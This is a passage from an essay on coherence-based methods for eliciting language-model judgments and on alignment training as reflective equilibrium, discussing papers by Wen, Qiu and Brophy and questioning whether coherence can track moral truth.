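None of these tasks involved judging a moral argument. The closest was comparing responses for harmlessness, but the correct answer there was whichever response most of four people preferred, so the result shows agreement with common opinion. Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can find only patterns that are already prominent in what the model has learned. If the truth about luxuries and famine is not the dominant view in the text a model learned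 from, ICM will probably miss it too.

One of the paper's illustrations has four claims to be labelled: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on a software test and writing correct code. Four ways of labelling them are consistent, including one that makes lying and cheating the harmless options. The method selects honesty and correct code only because the model has already learned how people use the word "harmless". Brandt had argued that coherence needs beliefs with some credibility of their own, and here that credibility comes from the training text.

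### A theory of why coherence helps

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods of this kind work and connects the explanation to reflective equilibrium, citing Rawls, Daniels and the formal models of Beisbart and Dellsén. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. This can be computed by taking the answers in order and finding the probability of each given those before it, whereas ICM scores each answer given all the others. Qiu and colleagues liken this difference to philosophers' dispute over whether mutual support is circular.

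Suppose, in an example that Qiu and colleagues do not give, that a model always judges buying the coat and buying the concert ticket alike, and gives a 90 per cent probability to both being permissible and 10 per cent to both being wrong. Under ICM's measure, either pair of verdicts gets a perfect score, because each verdict makes the other certain. Under the measure that Qiu and colleagues use, "both permissible" scores −0.15 and "both wrong" scores −3.32, because the probability of the first verdict also counts. Their measure therefore keeps the initial credibility that ICM's circular measure discards. But that credibility is only the probability the model learned from its training text. If nearly everyone in that text buys coats without questioning it, the permissive verdicts will be more probable whether or not they are right.

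Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers methods that combine some known answers with a penalty for sets of answers that are improbable under a chosen model. They prove that a guaranteed minimum for accuracy is highest when the model is as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. For facts about the world, a model trained on a vast amount of text is a reasonable candidate. They note that the theorem covers only a worst-case minimum, and that they haven't compared their method with its rivals in practice.

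The experiments are small. In one, a Llama model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent in the best setting, and from roughly 30 to 40 per cent on problems it had not used. In another, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, on instruction, convincing false ones. A tiny Qwen model assigned higher probabilities to the false solutions when it scored each solution alone. The honest ones did better when the score measured how much related solutions raised each solution's probability. A third experiment used open research questions. The results are evidence that comparing several outputs can reveal what a reader of one output would miss, at least in mathematics, where false steps tend to conflict with other things a model has learned.

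None of the experiments was about morality, but Qiu and colleagues use a moral example to answer the objection that a set of beliefs can be coherent but false. They say that defences of slavery failed because they proved incoherent with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights. I don't think this answers the objection. A defender of slavery could restore coherence by denying that everyone has such rights, and many did. A model trained only on slaveholders' writings might well assign a higher probability to that denial than to the idea of universal rights. Qiu and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether a model's training is enough to single out one best equilibrium.

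### Alignment training as reflective equilibrium

Developers also fit a model's judgments to principles when they train it to behave well. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) compares this training to reflective equilibrium. The raw training text corresponds to people's unfiltered moral reactions, and the preferences collected from human raters correspond to considered judgments. The trained model's dispositions correspond to moral principles. Background theories correspond to a written constitution, a list of principles that the AI company Anthropic uses when a model criticises and revises its own answers.

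Brophy thinks the parallel can improve training but fails in several respects. The designers do the reflecting, and the model has no moral commitments to revise. A background theory in ethics needs independent support, whereas the model is given its constitution as a set of instructions. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment can also be a reason to reject a principle, but developers may leave the constitution unchanged when a model's verdicts conflict with it.

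To correct this, Brophy proposes a coherence score. A program would look for contradictions among a model's judgments, its constitution and various ethical theories, and people would review the constitution if the contradictions persisted. The paper is a philosophical proposal with no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such a score would identify better moral reasoning.

A low score would be most informative, because a lasting contradiction means that something has to change. A high score would be harder to interpret. If developers train a model to follow a constitution and its verdicts then fit that constitution, the fit shows that the training worked, but it would have been just as good if they had trained the model on a worse constitution.
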